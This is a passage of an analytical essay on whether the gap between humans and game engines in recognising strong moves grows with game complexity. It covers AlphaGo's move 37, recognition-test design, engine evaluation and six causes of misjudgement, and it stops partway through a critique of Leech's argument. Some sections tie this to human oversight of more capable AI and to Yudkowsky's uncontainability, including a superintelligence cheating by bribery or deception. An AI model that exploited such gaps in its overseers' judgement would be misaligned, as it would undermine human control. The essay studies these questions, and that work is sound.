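# Does the gap between humans and AI in recognising strong moves grow with game complexity, and what follows for real-world decisions?

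## What it means to recognise a strong move, and how game complexity is measured

Computer programs called engines now play chess, Go and most other classic board games far better than any person. They often choose moves that strong human players would not have chosen, and occasionally ones that strong players take for mistakes. Recognising that such a move is good is different from being able to find it, and it matters whenever a person has to approve what a program proposes. People plausibly get worse at recognising good moves as games get more complex, and worse still outside games, where nobody has written down the rules. Testing this requires a clear idea of what recognising a move involves and how complexity is measured.

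### Move 37

The best-known example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an engine from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, in four of five games in Seoul.

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. White had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and with move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit, and it pushes the opponent's stone down towards the edge. The move is routine against a stone on the third line, but against one on the fourth line it lets the opponent take a broad strip of territory along the side, which players are traditionally taught is too much to give away.

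One live commentator told viewers he thought the move was original, and checked his screens again in case there had been an error, according to Google Arts & Culture's pages on a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican in London. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating in English, said in the American Go E-Journal that the move really surprised him. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, called it strange but beautiful, according to Haikara's University of Toronto interview with a member of the AlphaGo team. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play the move, and that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. By 2019 Fan Hui was saying, more strongly, that it went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would ever have made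 it.

These remarks make different claims. "No human would play it" is a prediction about what people choose, while "strange but beautiful" is a favourable verdict on the move. The plainest statement that professionals took the move for a mistake comes from *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written ten years after the event by the head of the company that built AlphaGo. The reactions from the time show surprise, and several show admiration. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as a mere machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move. Move 37 is therefore very strong evidence that people would not have found the move, but fairly weak evidence that they could not recognise it as strong.

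The 1 in 10,000 figure often quoted for move 37 has the same limitation. Google gave it just after the match as the chance that a human would play the move. Fan Hui says that it came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The part of AlphaGo best placed to supply it is a neural network that DeepMind first trained to predict human moves, using about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet Go server. If the figure came from that network, it estimates how often such players would choose the move. It doesn't measure how they would judge the move if they were shown it. The exact number would also deserve little weight, because the network had few examples of such unlikely moves to learn from.

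The figure also does not measure a move's quality. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. Commentators celebrated that move too, and it became known as "God's Touch". But Garlock (2016) reported the next day, in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, that Redmond had gone over the game carefully and become convinced that the move did not work. It won because AlphaGo answered it badly. A member of the DeepMind team later said that, with the fault in the program repaired, AlphaGo would have kept its advantage.

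Move 37 has held up better. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a later engine that anyone can download. KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit, but only after one other exchange (a move and the opponent's reply to it). Move 37 was therefore not KataGo's first choice at that point, but only the order of the moves is debatable.

### Finding, recognising and explaining

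Three abilities are in play here, and stories about move 37 tend to run them together.

Finding a move means coming up with it oneself from the position. Recognising a strong move means correctly judging that it is better than an alternative when shown both. Explaining a move means saying why it is strong, accurately enough that another player could check the reasons.

Research on chess supports the division. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies by the stage of thought each group examined. Their nine stages include separate ones for generating candidate moves, calculating where they lead, comparing alternatives, choosing one, and explaining the choice. Finding a move requires nearly all of these, whereas someone who has to recognise a move is given the candidates and only has to compare them.

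Failing to find a move is weak evidence that a player cannot recognise it. The move may never have come to mind, in which case pointing it out may be enough for the player to see that it is strong. But a player who considered the move and thought it looked bad has already failed to recognise it. We cannot distinguish these cases from a record of which moves people play, or from an estimate that a person would play a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

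Recognising a strong move is also different from being able to explain it. Hassabis remarks in the exhibition pages that top Go players often say they chose a move because it "felt right", and a player whose feeling is reliable recognises strong moves without being able to defend them. It is also easy to write a fluent argument for a bad move, and Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a plausible explanation may be incorrect or have no connection with the process that produced the move.

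A partial explanation of move 37 was available within hours. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connected it with two earlier stones. At move 15 AlphaGo had played a small threat that professionals normally save for much later in the game and never play before extending along the bottom edge. It added a supporting stone at move 29, and in Kierulf's reading the shoulder hit at 37 made the whole formation work so well that Black ended up with ten points of territory there. A strong player can examine that kind of reason on a board. Hassabis later said that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves afterwards. That is harder to use, because it describes how the game went, which someone judging move 37 cannot yet know.

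### A test of recognition

The definition of recognising suggests a simple experiment. Take a position and two moves, the engine's choice and a plausible alternative that is known to be weaker. Show both to a judge without saying which is which, and ask which is better. Repeat over many positions and count how often the judges prefer the stronger move. Call that share *p*. The recognition gap is the distance from a perfect score:

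gap = 100% − *p*

A judge who guesses scores 50%, so a gap of 50 points means the judge cannot tell the moves apart. If a judge knows the answer in a share *k* of the positions and guesses in the rest, then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*p* − 1. A score of 80% therefore means the judge knows the answer in 60% of the positions. Scores below 50% are also possible, and would mean that judges follow a rule of thumb that leads them away from strong moves, as the teaching about the fifth line might have done with move 37.

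A test in which people choose between an engine's move and an alternative is too easy if the alternative is a gross blunder, and uninformative if the two moves are nearly equal. The positions have to be a fair sample, since a collection of famous surprises such as Move 37 would exaggerate the gap. There also have to be enough of them, because guessing alone on 100 independent judgements produces scores anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

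The judges must also not know which move came from the engine, or they may defer to it. *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* contains commentaries that Fan Hui wrote after the match, with help from two leading professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, on games AlphaGo had played against itself. Asked about one odd early exchange, the two said that it was unusual but lost nothing. Because they knew that AlphaGo had played it and was stronger than they were, it is unclear whether they recognised that the exchange was sound or deferred to AlphaGo.

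Older game commentaries avoid this problem because their writers had no engine to defer to. A commentator judges moves that other people found in a finished game, which is close to recognition. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the time of the Lee match, points out that chess programs have since turned up many errors in classic commentaries. This suggests that the gap is real among experts, but it gives no rate, because nobody chose those commentaries as a sample or matched each move with a fixed alternative.

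### How anyone knows which move is stronger

The best possible answer key for the test is perfect play. In a game without chance or hidden information, every position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. An error is a move that makes that result worse. In small games, a computer can work out the result of every position. In chess, it can do so once only a few pieces remain, and the results are stored in tables called tablebases. In Go, exact solvers can handle some positions near the end of the game, where even KataGo has trouble matching them.

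Everywhere else, the answer key is the evaluation of a much stronger engine. The engine searches ahead from the position and gives each move a number, usually an estimated probability of winning in Go and often a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) in chess. A move's value loss is the difference between its number and the best move's number. If the best move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the value loss is 3 percentage points.

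Human opinion cannot replace this key in the positions that matter most. The American Go E-Journal reported that in the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's own estimate showed it winning from about the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

But an engine's estimate can be unreliable for a move it has barely searched, as an example in the forum thread *Verdict on AI verdicts on old pros* shows. A contributor ran the Go engine Leela Zero on a position for about 100,000 playouts, each of which explores one line of play a little further. The engine gave its top move a win rate of 48.8% and an alternative 42.3%, an apparent loss of about 6 points, but only 9 of the playouts had gone to the alternative. When the contributor played the alternative on the board and ran another 100,000 playouts from there, its win rate fell to 37.9%, a loss of about 11 points.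 The engine had ranked the two moves correctly but badly underestimated the difference between them. Anyone who wants to score human moves therefore has to make the engine search those moves thoroughly, which it does not do by default.

Even if an engine's evaluations are accurate, a person who disagrees with its first choice has not necessarily made an error, because many positions have several equally strong moves and the engine must pick one. *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo* describes a move that a professional had dismissed as incomprehensible, but that KataGo judged to be a loss of only 0.2%. The professional's criticism was far too harsh, but a player who avoided the move did nothing wrong either. A study that counts every departure from the engine's first choice as a failure will therefore overcount errors.

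Whether a move counts as strong also depends on what the engine is trying to maximise. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the second game against Lee, it played a move, number 167, that commentators called a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. The professional An Younggil later suggested that such a move might be better read as a declaration of victory. A judge who thinks in points will call a move like that weak, and will be correct about the points. KataGo estimates both the score and the chance of winning, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, so a tester can at least tell the judges which to compare.

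The claim that an engine is "much stronger" has a measure of its own. Elo ratings turn results between players into numbers, such that a difference of *D* points gives the higher-rated player an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 means about 0.91. Only differences have a meaning, and only among players whose results connect them. A chess rating of 2800 and a Go rating of 2800 have nothing to do with each other.

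### How large a game is

When people call Go more complex than chess they usually mean that it is larger. One way to measure size is to count the legal positions. The standard counts for five games are these:

| Game | Legal positions | Is perfect play known? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Yes |
| Connect Four (7 × 6) | about 4.5 × 10^12 | Yes |
| Checkers (8 × 8) | about 5 × 10^20 | Yes, from the starting position |
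| Chess | about 5 × 10^44 (an estimate) | Only with few pieces left |
| Go (19 × 19) | about 2.1 × 10^170 | No |

Another way to measure a game's complexity is to count the possible courses of play. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* gives the usual averages of about 35 options per turn and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 options and 150 turns for Go. Multiplying the options turn by turn gives roughly 35^80, or 10^124, courses of play for chess and 250^150, or 10^360, for Go.

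Go is more complex than chess by both counts, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which count is used. Go has about 10^125 times as many positions as chess and about 10^236 times as many courses of play. Google DeepMind's page says that Go is a googol (10^100) times more complex than chess, which matches neither figure and is best read as "very much more".

A different measure of complexity is the length of a game's skill ladder, which is the number of steps from a beginner to the best player, human or engine. A player one step above another scores about 75% against them, a gap of about 200 Elo points. Tic-tac-toe has hardly any steps, because an attentive adult soon learns to play it perfectly and no engine can do better. Chess and Go have many, and engines now occupy the top steps in both games.

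The ladder is attractive here because it measures how much there is to know about a game, whereas a count of positions measures only how much there is to search. But its upper steps rest on games between programs, and they may not translate into an advantage over people. DeepMind rated the AlphaGo that beat Lee at 3,739 and its successor AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at 5,185. The difference of 1,446 points puts AlphaGo Zero about seven steps above a program that had already beaten one of the best players alive. Go players also measure strength by handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker side needs at the start to make the game even. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo Master, the version from early 2017, was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. Yet Lantz's *go lives* reports that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo, starting with two extra stones, won two of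 three games against KataGo. Three games are a small sample, and Shin may simply be better than Lee was, but the result suggests that the gap between the best human and the best engine is smaller than the ratings imply.

### Large games and difficult positions

In the recognition test, a judge has one position and two moves, and none of these measures describes that task. The relevant measure is position difficulty, meaning how likely people are to go wrong in that position, whatever the size of the game. Researchers estimate it from the errors people make.

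A game's size does not determine its difficulty. Suppose that in tic-tac-toe each player also had to name a whole number between one and a million on every turn, and that the numbers had no effect. There would be 10^54 times as many ways to play a full nine-turn game, but the game would be no harder. Chess endings with seven pieces on the board are a tiny part of chess, yet some take hundreds of accurate moves to win, by routes that no grandmaster can follow. Go has 10^170 positions, but in many of them a beginner can see that a group of stones is about to be captured and that one move saves it.

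The hypothesis that the gap grows with complexity combines two claims: that people recognise strong moves less often in the harder positions of a single game, and that they recognise them less often in larger games, across the positions that arise in play. The second follows from the first only if players of larger games face hard positions more often, or face harder ones, and a count of legal positions cannot show whether they do.

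## Why people fail to recognise strong moves

Whether positions are harder to judge in larger games depends on what makes them hard to judge. At least six things can lead someone to mistake a strong move for a weak one. They often occur together, and some would hardly count as errors outside a recognition test.

### The benefit lies too far ahead

A move's quality depends on the continuations it makes possible and those it prevents (*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026), so nobody can judge it from the current board alone. The thorough way to work it out is minimax, which Klein (2022) sets out step by step in *Neural Networks for Chess*. The player lists every move, every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the final positions. Working backwards from these, the player carries back the lowest score wherever the opponent is to move and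 the highest wherever it is their own turn. The score carried back to each first move is that move's value.

The list is enormous. With 35 options per turn, looking eight turns ahead (four by each side) gives

35^8 ≈ 2.25 × 10^12

or about 2 trillion lines of play. Showing the judge the two candidate moves helps less than one might expect. The first turn now has 2 options where it had 35, which leaves 2 × 35^7, or about 129 billion lines. That is a saving by a factor of 17.5, and looking one turn further ahead costs more than that.

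Programs save work by dropping lines of play that cannot change the answer. In one position that Klein searched three turns deep, this cut the number of positions visited from 46,828 to 9,050. People go much further and drop lines that merely look bad, so they can miss a move that looks bad at first but proves strong later. Klein's example is the "Greek gift", a chess sacrifice in which White's bishop captures a pawn next to the castled king and the king takes the bishop. White has lost a bishop for a pawn, but a few turns later either gives checkmate or wins material. A beginner who looks one turn ahead rejects the sacrifice, while an experienced player who has seen the pattern before chooses it at a glance.

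*Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found a similar pattern in moves that users consider brilliant. An engine that examined only 10 positions gave these moves a low chance of winning, but when it searched further, it gave them a higher chance than other moves.

The best measurements of how far people look ahead come from a game that psychologists designed for the purpose. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty. It searches a tree of continuations, discards branches that score poorly, and sometimes misses a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best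 line in that tree.

Over five sessions of play, thirty people's planning depth rose by about a quarter of a turn per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points in total. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a phone version. The absolute depths, typically four to six turns, are less reliable than the increases, because participants reported looking less far ahead and only the first few turns of such a plan are concrete.

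The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players, and later work attributed their advantage to seeing which moves to consider. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, offers evidence that calculation still matters among the strongest players. He gave a chess engine's calculations to a network that predicts human moves. On fast games by people rated above 3000 on the website Lichess, the share of moves it predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was largest where the original network's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the human had avoided that move.

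All of this concerns the moves people choose. But van Opheusden and colleagues also ran something close to a recognition test, in which 40 people saw 84 positions with two moves marked and picked the one they preferred. The 58.6% that the researchers report is the share of these choices that their model predicted, and it does not tell us how often people picked the better move. It does allow a rough upper bound. Half of the pairs contained two moves of equal value. A rival predictor that always picked the truly better move, and guessed between equals, did worse than the model. If "worse" means that it predicted fewer choices, and people preferred the better move in a share *a* of the unequal pairs, then

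25% + *a*/2 < 58.6%

so *a* was below about 67%. The researchers had selected the positions to be challenging, so this says little about ordinary play.

People who can't see far enough ahead to judge a move have to rely on their opinion of whoever made it, so they can also overrate a move. In the first game of their 1997 match, IBM's computer Deep Blue made a rook move that puzzled the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He and his team analysed it and concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated a checkmate 20 or more moves away. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's builders, a bug caused the move.

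### The move breaks a rule that is usually right

Players who cannot calculate to the end of the game rely on rules of thumb. Chess beginners learn to bring out their pieces and leave the pawns at the edge of the board alone, because pushing those pawns uses up turns and can expose their king.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program that extended AlphaGo's methods to chess, often broke this rule. It had learned chess by playing against itself, and it tended to advance a rook's pawn, one of the two at the edges, early in the game towards the opponent's castled king. If the pawn got close enough, it took escape squares away from the king and could keep doing so for the rest of the game. Such a pawn may win nothing by force for 20 moves, so a judge who checks only the next few turns finds no reason to overrule the beginner's rule. Klein writes that AlphaZero's sacrifices similarly brought long-term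 positional advantages but no immediate gain.

Relying on the rule is still sensible, because a judge who abandoned it would do worse overall. Suppose the rule picks the better of two moves in 95% of the positions where it applies. A judge who knows only the rule scores 95% on a fair sample of those positions, but zero on the ones where the engine rightly breaks it. The judge needs a way to recognise the exceptions, such as checking whether the opponent has already castled on that side and whether the centre is stable enough for a slow attack.

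### The engine is maximising something else

Like AlphaGo against Lee, an engine that maximises its chance of winning will give up points to make a win safer.

Suppose a player who is ahead has two moves to choose from. A quiet move protects a large group and wins by half a point 95% of the time. An ambitious move takes more territory but leaves the group open to attack, and it wins by 20 points 90% of the time. Assume that when either move fails, the player loses by 10 points. The average margins are then

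quiet move: 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0

ambitious move: 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 10 = 17

A judge who counts points calls the quiet move slack because it gives up 17 points. But the ambitious move doubles the risk of losing, from 5% to 10%. Both calculations are correct. The judge could study the position at length and still reject the quiet move, but would accept it at once if told that only the result matters.

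In chess the same confusion arises between pawns and winning chances. A centipawn score is not a probability, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out, and engines convert one into the other with a roughly logistic curve. Take the curve

*W* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*/270))

where *c* is the score in centipawns and *W* the chance of winning, which is close to the curve that Lichess uses. A player who slips from 0 to −100 centipawns falls from 50% to 41%. A player who slips from +800 to +700 falls only from 95% to 93%. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests the chess commentary of language models, grades moves by the loss in winning chances for this reason. A judge who grades them in pawns will condemn a move that gives back a pawn to reach a simple, certain win.

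### The move works only with an exact follow-up

An engine rates a move as if it will also play the moves that follow, but a person who plays that move has to find the later ones without help.

Suppose a sharp move gives a 60% chance of winning if five exact moves follow it, and 30% if any of them goes wrong. A solid alternative gives 52% and needs no special care. The engine is right to rank the sharp move first. But a player who finds each exact move with probability 0.8 finds all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the sharp move is worth only

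30% + 0.33 × 30% ≈ 40%

to that player. It becomes the better choice only for someone who finds each of the five moves about 94% of the time.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with team chess. Each team had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which would play. The weak program was Maia, a network that imitates human players, in this case people in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. One team's strong program was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The other team's strong program looked two turns ahead and allowed for the chance that a weak player would move next.

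That program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess but 66.5% in the team game. Its own moves lost slightly more winning probability than Leela's, an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

Part of that advantage came from setting traps for the other team's weak player, so the result does not isolate the difficulty of following up. The partners were also programs imitating people. Programs tuned to Maia did badly when the researchers replaced it with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, which suggests that the moves a player can follow up depend on style as well as strength. Strong human players also adjust to their partners. In "hand and brain" chess, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that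 when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks an inferior move that the partner will handle better.

The imitations have improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the design behind Maia-3, which Carlson calls the most accurate predictor of human moves. Human games also provide some evidence. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared people rated about 1500 with an engine set to the same rating, starting from equally favourable positions. On average, the people scored about 0.08 of a point less per game than the engine, and the shortfall tended to be larger when the starting advantage was greater.

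This makes some apparent failures of recognition ambiguous. *Hallucinations on the Board* left out 60 of its 325 positions because the move played had lowered the player's winning probability by between 10 and 20 percentage points. Human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, often for sound practical reasons. A judge who rejects the sharp move in the example above would lose a mark in a recognition test but might still be right about which move to play. A tester can avoid the problem by asking which move is better if an engine plays on from there.

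### The difference is too small to see

Two moves can differ by less than the judge is able to perceive. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, gives this a simple form. If the best move is worth Δ centipawns more than the second best, a player picks it with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is the player's resolution. Barthelemy uses values of 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts, based loosely on earlier data about players' choices. The formula then gives these chances of picking the better move:

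| Difference between the moves | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centipawns | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 30 centipawns | 57% | 65% | 95% |
| 100 centipawns | 73% | 88% | over 99% |

These figures come from a model, not a trial with human judges. If they are roughly right, the same expert would have a recognition gap of 27 points on the closest pairs and almost none on the widest.

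Barthelemy also multiplies these probabilities along the engine's recommended line, which shows how small differences between moves make the line harder to follow exactly. Over eight turns, his simulated beginners face an average of 6 to 7 bits of uncertainty. Six bits correspond to a 1 in 64 chance of picking every move in the line correctly.

Players' ability to tell better moves from worse ones may also depend on how lopsided the game is. *Daniel Kahneman 1934 2024* (2024), a post on a computer science blog, reports that players' average errors in centipawns grow steadily as one side's advantage grows, for amateurs and grandmasters alike. It concludes that people perceive differences relative to the size of the advantage, much as a small weight is harder to notice on top of a heavy load. But it acknowledges that the program's own scores may also vary more in lopsided positions. *London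 Calling* (2018), an earlier post on the same blog, notes that a slip that would halve a player's chances in a level game might only reduce them from 90% to 85% when the player is well ahead. Players may therefore see the difference and not care. Records of chosen moves can't show whether they saw it, but a recognition test could.

In Go, the differences between moves can be smaller than engines can measure. In the 2018 forum thread *Why humans fail against AI*, hyperpape and Fairbairn discuss an opening position devised by the Japanese professional O Meien. The obvious move for White divides the right side of the board, where Black would otherwise build a large position. O suggested letting Black have the side and then reducing it with a shoulder hit. Professionals would previously have avoided a shoulder hit so early because it helps Black secure territory. The engine Leela Zero's evaluation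 largely supported his suggestion. It put the chance of winning at 52.4% for its top-rated move, in another corner, and 52.1% for the obvious move.

Another contributor, Bill Spight, objected that a difference of 0.3 percentage points was well within the engines' margin of error. Results from a different engine, ELF, supported his point, as it chose another move and barely searched Leela Zero's top choice. Real differences of this size do add up, since a player who loses 0.3 points on each of 100 moves loses about 30 in total, but none of those moves alone would justify much alarm.

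### The judge lacks a fact or a concept

In a chess ending, an extra bishop and pawn normally win easily. However, if the pawn is on the edge of the board and the bishop cannot control the corner square where the pawn would become a queen, the defending king can draw by reaching that corner, because nothing can drive it out. A defender who knows this can sometimes save a lost game by giving up a knight for the opponent's only other pawn. A player who does not know it would see the move only as losing a knight.

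In principle a judge could work this out, because every fact about chess follows from the rules, but without the right concept the search would be too long. Even a very large search can fail to make up for a missing concept. The engine Rybka could examine far more lines than any human, yet it lost a 2008 game to Nakamura after the pawns had locked together. Rybka was ahead in material and avoided a draw by repetition, because its evaluation gave too much weight to the extra material and too little to the blocked position.

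Players who have a concept may also be unable to explain it. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder. Shredder kept making a poor positional move, so Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with it, hoping to program a fix. The player could only say that "you just don't play like that". When an engine has a concept that humans lack, somebody has to extract it before it can be taught. DeepMind researchers later tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to a few grandmasters.

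Four-in-a-row has few concepts to miss. Over five sessions, laboratory players did not get better at judging which patterns mattered, though users of the phone version, who started out worse at this, did improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect such knowledge to matter more in chess and Go, where many important features are not obvious and people learn them only through long experience or teaching. Outside games, a judge may lack facts that cannot be worked out from the known rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls the extreme case of this strong uncontainability.

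### What thinking time can cure, and what a larger game makes worse

More thinking time should help most when a move's benefit lies too far ahead to see quickly. *Science of Chess*, a Chess.com series, describes a study that estimated the value of longer thought by comparing a shallow engine search with a deep one. When both searches find the same best move, further calculation adds little.

Extra time does not always improve judgement. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With longer limits, people planned further ahead but played no better. According to the researchers' model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the gain. Twenty seconds is very short, so this is weak evidence about someone who has an hour to judge a move.

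The work on brilliant moves provides stronger evidence for the limits of calculation. The study repeated its search with Maia's human-like judgement in place of the engine's. The brilliant moves' estimated chances stayed much lower than with the engine's judgement, even as the search examined more positions. Looking further ahead helps only if a player can tell whether the resulting positions are good or bad.

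The six causes therefore need different remedies, and we have no reason to expect them all to grow with the size of the game. The last column lists predictions.

| Cause | What would help the judge | In a larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Distant benefit | Time, and better judgement of final positions | Worse if benefits arrive later |
| Broken rule | Knowing the exceptions, or time to calculate them | Worse if players rely more on rules |
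| Different quantity | Being told the goal | No change |
| Exact follow-up | Practice, or stating who will play on | Worse if longer sequences must be exact |
| Small difference | A finer sense of value | More common, but cheaper per move |
| Missing concept | New knowledge | Worse if there is more to know |

The number of options per turn matters less than it seems. With 250 options per turn, eight turns of Go give about 1.5 × 10^19 lines, nearly 7 million times as many as in chess. But a judge who considers only three sensible moves per turn has 3^8, or 6,561, lines to examine in either game. Judging becomes harder if the sensible moves are difficult to pick out, or if a move pays off after 50 turns instead of five.

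Longer games should also contain more small differences between moves, because the same chance of winning is spread over more decisions. Missing concepts are the hardest to predict. A game with many levels of skill has more to learn, but players inherit what earlier players worked out. People have studied Go for well over 2,000 years, so players of a much smaller game invented last year could have more gaps in their knowledge.

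## Three answers on whether the gap grows with complexity

Counting a game's possible positions cannot settle whether the gap grows with complexity, and writers on the question disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gavin Leech give reasons to expect that it does, and that it is widest in the real world. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI when he wrote this, argues that people can usually judge work they could not have produced themselves. If so, a judge's knowledge and means of checking matter more than the size of the problem. Boaz Barak, Ben Edelman, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that games are a good guide to the real world, because chance limits the gains from better planning outside games.

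None of them had a recognition test in mind. Most were arguing about whether people can control AI systems more capable than themselves, and they tend to conflate finding a move with recognising one.

### The gap grows and is widest in the real world

Yudkowsky starts with tic-tac-toe. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person also plays perfectly. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that carries much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, calls such a player containable, meaning roughly that people can foresee everything it might do. In chess, by contrast, if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves, though so far this concerns only finding moves.

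Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and that we cannot use what we know of its workings to put firm limits on what someone could achieve in it. His examples run from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games, through real-world tic-tac-toe, to the human brain, the internet and the whole world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because its players can do things other than make moves.

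Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes the same point with chess. A player who wants to win a real game could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, or choose the move most likely to fool this particular opponent. Most things in the world affect many other things, so the options are hard to list, let alone judge. It claims only that we should give any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) at least a one in three chance of being uncontainable, unless it can do little more than report which mathematical statements are provable.

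Strong uncontainability concerns whether people can recognise a solution when they see it. Suppose somebody in the 10th century wants to cool a house. They understand the problem, and might think of moving somewhere colder or running water from a stream through the living room. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Even if they saw the complete blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because they do not know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor, and they could not work this out just by thinking faster.

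In a recognition test that paired the blueprint with the stream, this judge would choose the stream, and on a set of such pairs the judge could score well below 50%. But the judge's scepticism is reasonable, because most drawings of unfamiliar machines show machines that don't work. Somebody who rejected all of them would do well on a fair sample, much like the chess beginner who never pushes a rook's pawn.

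Yudkowsky gives considerations on both sides. In favour of a growing gap, he says that some domains are complicated and only partly understood. His main example is human psychology, because people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it. He also argues that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

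However, we understand some domains well. Chemists know precisely what the rules of chemical reactions are and why they hold, so we can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. We also see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If physics allowed something like faster-than-light travel, somebody would probably have used it to get here, so the absence of visitors is weak evidence that even the most capable agents face limits.

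I-beams, vaccines and radio all support the historical argument, but it is weaker as an argument about complexity. Cooling a house was no larger a problem in the 20th century than in the 10th. People just knew more by then. A judge with unlimited time could verify any strong chess move from the rules, but a 10th-century judge could not learn how gases behave just by thinking, even with unlimited time. Yudkowsky puts tic-tac-toe, chess and the air conditioner on a single scale, which hides that the first step adds calculation and the second adds missing facts.

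A defender can reply that the more things affect each other in a domain, the more undiscovered facts it probably contains, and the more of them a capable agent could use. This seems right on average, but there are exceptions such as chemistry, where a huge number of possible reactions obey known laws.

The real world also lets people test some options by trying them, which a single chess move does not. Somebody in the 10th century who could switch the machine on would feel the cold air within minutes. In Arbital's version of the example, the observer must judge the sketch without running the machine or hearing how it works. That restriction is fair for a decision that people can make only once, such as whether to go to war, but much less so for a device they can easily try out.

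### From disagreement to error

Leech, in *A ceiling for human expertise*, reaches a similar conclusion from data. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero showed how often the program's neural network gave its highest probability to the move that a human professional had played. The answer was about 50% at best. Leech argues as follows:

1. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person.
2. It would play differently from the best people on 50% of moves.
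3. So the best people make suboptimal moves at least 50% of the time.
4. Go is an excellent game for people to learn, because it has few rules, gives quick and objective feedback, and suits intuition.
5. So people should have mastered Go more completely than they have mastered more complex fields.
6. So experts in more complex fields should make suboptimal decisions at least 50% of the time.

For step 4, he cites Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied how people become experts. Ericsson held that people learn when they have a well-defined goal, motivation, feedback, and many chances to repeat and refine what they do. Go provides all of these, but running a company provides few.

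Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. If every position in a game offered exactly two equally strong moves, and two perfect players each picked between them at random, they would disagree on half their moves without either making an error.

A more mixed case gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that half of all positions have three equally strong moves and the other half have only one. Two perfect players would then disagree in

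1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

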